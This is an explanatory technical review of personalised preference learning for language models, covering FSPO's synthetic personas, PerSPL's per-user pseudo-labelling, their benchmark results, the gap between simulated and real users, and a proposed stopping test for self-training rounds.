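*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses invented users. It puts up to eight of a user's labelled comparisons in a language model's prompt, then trains the model to give a higher probability to the response that the same user prefers on a new question. The loss is closely related to DPO's, so the model can write personalised answers or serve as a reward model. Training repeatedly draws new samples of each user's comparisons, which encourages the model to infer a user's preferences from examples instead of memorising individuals.

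In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Training favours descriptions close to the user's true profile, which is possible only because the users are invented and their profiles are known.

The training data contain over a million synthetic comparisons in three tasks. The most general task, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, with 30 for each combination of age, gender and location. Singh and colleagues found that the data had to be both varied and consistent for the training to carry over to real people.

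To vary the answers, a model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes one answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, following a recipe book and taking a class. Answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94 (1 means identical) when a small model sampled them with a lot of randomness. Writing from viewpoints lowered this to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

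Consistency is harder because a short persona doesn't specify most of a user's tastes. If it doesn't mention food, the labelling model may choose vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When GPT-4o finds that a persona doesn't determine which response the user would prefer, it picks one at random and adds a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice again. It then relabels the user's comparisons with the completed persona, shows each pair in both orders, and discards pairs where the order changes the choice. Completing the personas reduced the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is equivalent to going from making the same choice 66% of the time to making it 97% of the time.

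Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, since a model can only apply what it learned from one user to another if the two have something in common. They argue that the random choices make the personas less stereotyped. But random choices also remove real correlations between tastes, which a model could otherwise use to guess preferences that a user's few comparisons don't reveal.

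### FSPO's results for simulated and real people

The table shows win rates on Roleplay against the untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, for personas and questions that were not in the training data. GPT-4o was given each persona when it judged the answers.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with the user's comparisons in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Preference training without information about the user | 72.4% |
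| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 90.3% |
| Untrained model with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

Preference training without any personalisation accounts for 22 points of FSPO's 33-point lead over the untrained model, and adapting to the user adds about 10. FSPO's 82.6% win rate also depends on having eight comparisons. With four, it was 72.1%, no better than training without information about the user.

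In the test on real people, 50 Prolific participants chose between responses to nine questions and then judged personalised answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers 68.2% of the time over the untrained model's, and 72.3% of the time over those of a model trained only on example answers. The margin of error is at least 4 points. The researchers matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints, so these can't explain the preference.

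This is good evidence that training on invented users can help real ones, but not that adapting to each person caused the improvement. Participants did not compare FSPO with the model given the same kind of preference training without personalisation. If personalisation accounted for the same share of the lead as it did with simulated users, it would contribute about 6 of the 18 points above 50%. Showing some participants answers personalised for somebody else would have measured the effect of personalisation directly. Most of the questions were requests for recommendations, and the researchers deliberately left out questions about values.

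In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a model without personalisation. This gain also needs independent confirmation, because it is about twice as large as LoRe's disputed gain and the appendix gives few details of the test.

### Combining real users with generated text

Some methods generate only part of the data. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write personalised book reviews and found that model-written text worked about as well as other people's real reviews as the rejected response. But a model trained on model-written rejections might partly learn to tell human writing from generated writing, the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in safety training. This could also improve the test results, which measured overlap with real reviews.

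*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) has a strong model predict a user's response from a profile and trains another model on the most probable answer. This discards the strong model's uncertainty, because a "like" predicted with 55% probability gets the same label as one predicted with 95%. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) generates whole conversations in which users correct the chatbot, rephrase requests or reject suggestions, because people often express preferences this way.

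### PerSPL: labelling unjudged responses for each user

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps real users' comparisons and adds a shared pool of unlabelled responses. Each item in the pool is a single response to a prompt, and the reward model gives it a pseudo-label for each user, so the same response can be a good example for one user and a bad one for another. Like LoRe, PerSPL combines a few shared basis rewards, using different weights for each user.

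The first difficulty is that a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred and rejected responses scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a response from the pool is not paired with another, so its score has to be compared with a threshold that applies to all prompts. A threshold of 50 would mark both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad. Across the two prompts, there are four ways to pair a preferred response with a rejected one, and the scores rank three of these pairs correctly and one (1 against 100) incorrectly.

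Subtracting each pair's average turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5, and any threshold between those values then separates good from bad. PerSPL can't subtract an average from an unpaired response, so it trains the model to produce centred scores in the first place. It adds a penalty to the loss for each labelled pair:

penalty = 0.01 × ((r(preferred) + r(rejected)) / 2)².

In the example, this is about 101 for the first pair and 0.0025 for the second, so training pushes the first pair's scores down towards zero. Xu and colleagues prove that comparing preferred and rejected responses across prompts raises the expected loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair averages. Centring reduces that variance from 2,500 to 0 in the example.

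PerSPL then calibrates the scores by estimating how likely each user is to choose a response with a given score. Suppose a user's three preferred responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the three rejected ones score −0.7, −0.4 and 0.3. PerSPL fits the curve that best matches these outcomes without falling as the score rises. The estimated probability is 0% for scores up to −0.4, 50% between 0.2 and 0.3, where the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one, and 100% from 0.6 upwards.

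A confidence threshold τ then determines which responses to use. With τ = 0.8, a pool response that scores 0.7 becomes a good example for this user, one that scores −0.5 becomes a bad example, and one that scores 0.25 gets no label. The estimates are overconfident because the 100% estimate is based on only two responses and the reward model has already trained on the comparisons used for calibration.

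Finally, PerSPL trains a new reward model from random starting weights on both the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels. The loss for a pseudo-label is −log σ(r − δ) for a good example and −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one, where r is the model's score for the example and δ is the score at which the user's curve reaches 50%. The new model then relabels the pool, and the cycle repeats.

### How much PerSPL gains

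Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with earlier methods on four datasets. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates each user with a random weighted mix of ten existing reward models. The HelpSteer2 users are partly simulated. People rated the responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, but the researchers invented each user's weights for those qualities. Reddit and Chatbot Arena have real users. The table shows accuracy for new users.

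| Method | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparisons per new user* | 9 | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, unpersonalised | 82.4% | 67.4% | 64.6% | 76.9% |
| Bradley–Terry, unpersonalised | 89.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| VPL (GPT-2) | 89.8% | 59.6% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| PAL (OPT-350M) | 85.2% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| LoRe | 94.0% | 70.1% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
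| MRM | 92.0% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

VPL and PAL ran on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, language models much older and smaller than the 8-billion-parameter reward model that supplied features to the other methods. The low scores of VPL and PAL are therefore not a fair measure of the two methods.

On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL scores 4.1 points above the off-the-shelf reward model and 2.6 above LoRe. The dataset has only 38 users, 19 of them treated as new in each run, and 571 test comparisons. Over all 38 users, the lead over LoRe is 2.2 points, or about a dozen comparisons. The reported confidence intervals exclude zero, but they reflect variation between repeated runs on the same 38 people, so a different group could give a different result.

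On Reddit, PerSPL scores 5.5 points higher than the better unpersonalised model. That may overstate the benefit, because Cai and colleagues' ordinary model reached 67.8% on the same kind of test.

Most of PerSPL's lead over LoRe does not come from the unlabelled data. When Xu and colleagues trained PerSPL's reward model without the unlabelled pool or centring, it scored 71.1% on HelpSteer2 and 69.7% on Reddit for new users, already ahead of LoRe, which has the same architecture. With centring, adding the pool raised accuracy across four settings by only 0.0 to 0.6 points for new users, and by 0.5 to 1.8 points for users whose comparisons had helped train the basis rewards.

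Centring is essential if a developer does use the pool. Without it, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for known users and by 1.1 to 7.1 points for new ones. The confidence threshold mattered much less, and effectively removing it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

The pool of unlabelled responses should also resemble the responses in the labelled comparisons. In a test on simulated users with a fifth of the labels reversed, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the same models had written the pool and the labelled responses, but 0.7 points when other models had written the pool.

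### Why simulated users are easier to predict

PerSPL's accuracy is 25 points higher on PersonalLLM than on Reddit. One reason is that each simulated user in PersonalLLM always applies the same formula, while a real person may answer the same question differently on another day. If a person would repeat 80% of their choices, each choice would reflect their settled preference about 89% of the time. A model that is right about 95.5% of settled preferences would then predict only 85% of the choices, so this much inconsistency would explain about 10 of the 25 points.

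These simulated users also suit PerSPL, as they did LoRe, because their tastes are weighted mixes of reward models. The HelpSteer2 users' tastes are weighted mixes of human ratings instead, and PerSPL reaches only 71.2% on them. This suggests that simulated users are easy to predict mainly when a model also supplies their judgements.

Zollo and colleagues designed their simulated users as a varied test for developing methods, and do not claim that they closely resemble people. The users disagree more than ordinary personas. One response won a majority of the users' votes on about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when a reward model judged as a series of personas. This makes them a better test of whether a method can adapt, but it doesn't show that real people disagree in the same ways.

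Studies of simulated users who hold conversations also find a gap between simulators and real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) scores simulators on how closely their behaviour and judgements match people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for humans. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining complementary simulators narrowed the gap somewhat.

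In *PRISM-X*, the best test with real people, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and had each one talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM comparisons. Another had also learned a representation of each participant through a personalised form of DPO. Participants preferred these two models to the other two, which were the original model and one with a description of the user in its prompt. However, adapting to the individual was only marginally better than training on the pooled data. Some tastes may have changed in two years, which would reduce the benefit of personalisation.

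The personalised method had looked more impressive on simulated users. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) tested it on some who always prefer the shorter response, which makes an empty response ideal for them. The model learned to respond accordingly, but few real preferences are this simple.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the four models roughly as the real ones did. But they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. They also talked about different topics and were more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. A developer can therefore use simulated users to discard weak methods, but needs real users to measure how much personalisation helps.

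Even tests with real users cover an unusual group. The 38 people in PerSPL's Chatbot Arena test each had at least 25 comparisons available for training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only about 1% of the site's 13,383 users after filtering.

### How self-training can entrench a misreading

Self-training can turn a coincidence in a user's first comparisons into a lasting error. In the earlier example, the user preferred formal answers, but the ones they chose also happened to be longer, so the reward model learned to favour length. It then labels long responses in the pool as good and short ones as bad. If half of the long responses are informal, half of those "good" labels are wrong. The calibration can't detect this error because it uses the same comparisons that caused it.

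The next model starts from new weights but learns the same misreading from the pseudo-labels. The real comparisons stay in the training data and carry 60% to 80% of the weight in PerSPL's loss, but they can't correct the error because they appear to support it. As with West-of-N, filtering out uncertain labels doesn't help, because the model assigns high confidence to the wrong labels.

Average accuracy may hide such errors, and Xu and colleagues did not measure the pseudo-labels' accuracy for different groups. The people most at risk are probably those whose tastes the basis rewards capture poorly, since the model is more likely to explain their choices by something other than their tastes.

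### A stopping test with real comparisons

A developer needs new choices from real users to decide whether another round of self-training helps. Randomly chosen comparisons are an inefficient test because two successive models rank most pairs the same way. If a round changes 5% of rankings and raises accuracy by 0.6 points, the developer would need about 3,750 held-out comparisons for an even chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level. Only about 190 of them, the ones the two models rank differently, would affect the result. It is cheaper to ask users about such pairs directly:

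1. Train a first model on real comparisons only, after setting aside some comparisons from each user for a final check.
2. Run one round with pseudo-labels and find pairs that the old and new models rank in opposite orders.
3. Ask 100 users to judge one such pair each, without showing them either model's ranking. Keep their answers out of training and calibration until the test is over.
4. Accept the new model only if it agrees with at least 59 of the 100 choices. If the two models were equally good, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Otherwise, stop and keep the old model.
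5. After the last accepted round, compare the final model with the first one on the comparisons set aside in step 1, overall and for each group large enough to test.

Pairs on which the models disagree are also more likely to reveal the misreading in the example. The set-aside comparisons may contain the same coincidence as the training data, but comparing a short formal answer with a long informal one distinguishes the two explanations.

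A small real gain will often fail this test, but stopping then does little harm. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit, new users would have lost at most 0.6 points on average by staying with a model trained only on real comparisons. One answer is not enough to show that the model is wrong about a particular user's preferences. Still, if a user rejects the new model's choice, the developer can return to the first model for that user and ask about another pair later.
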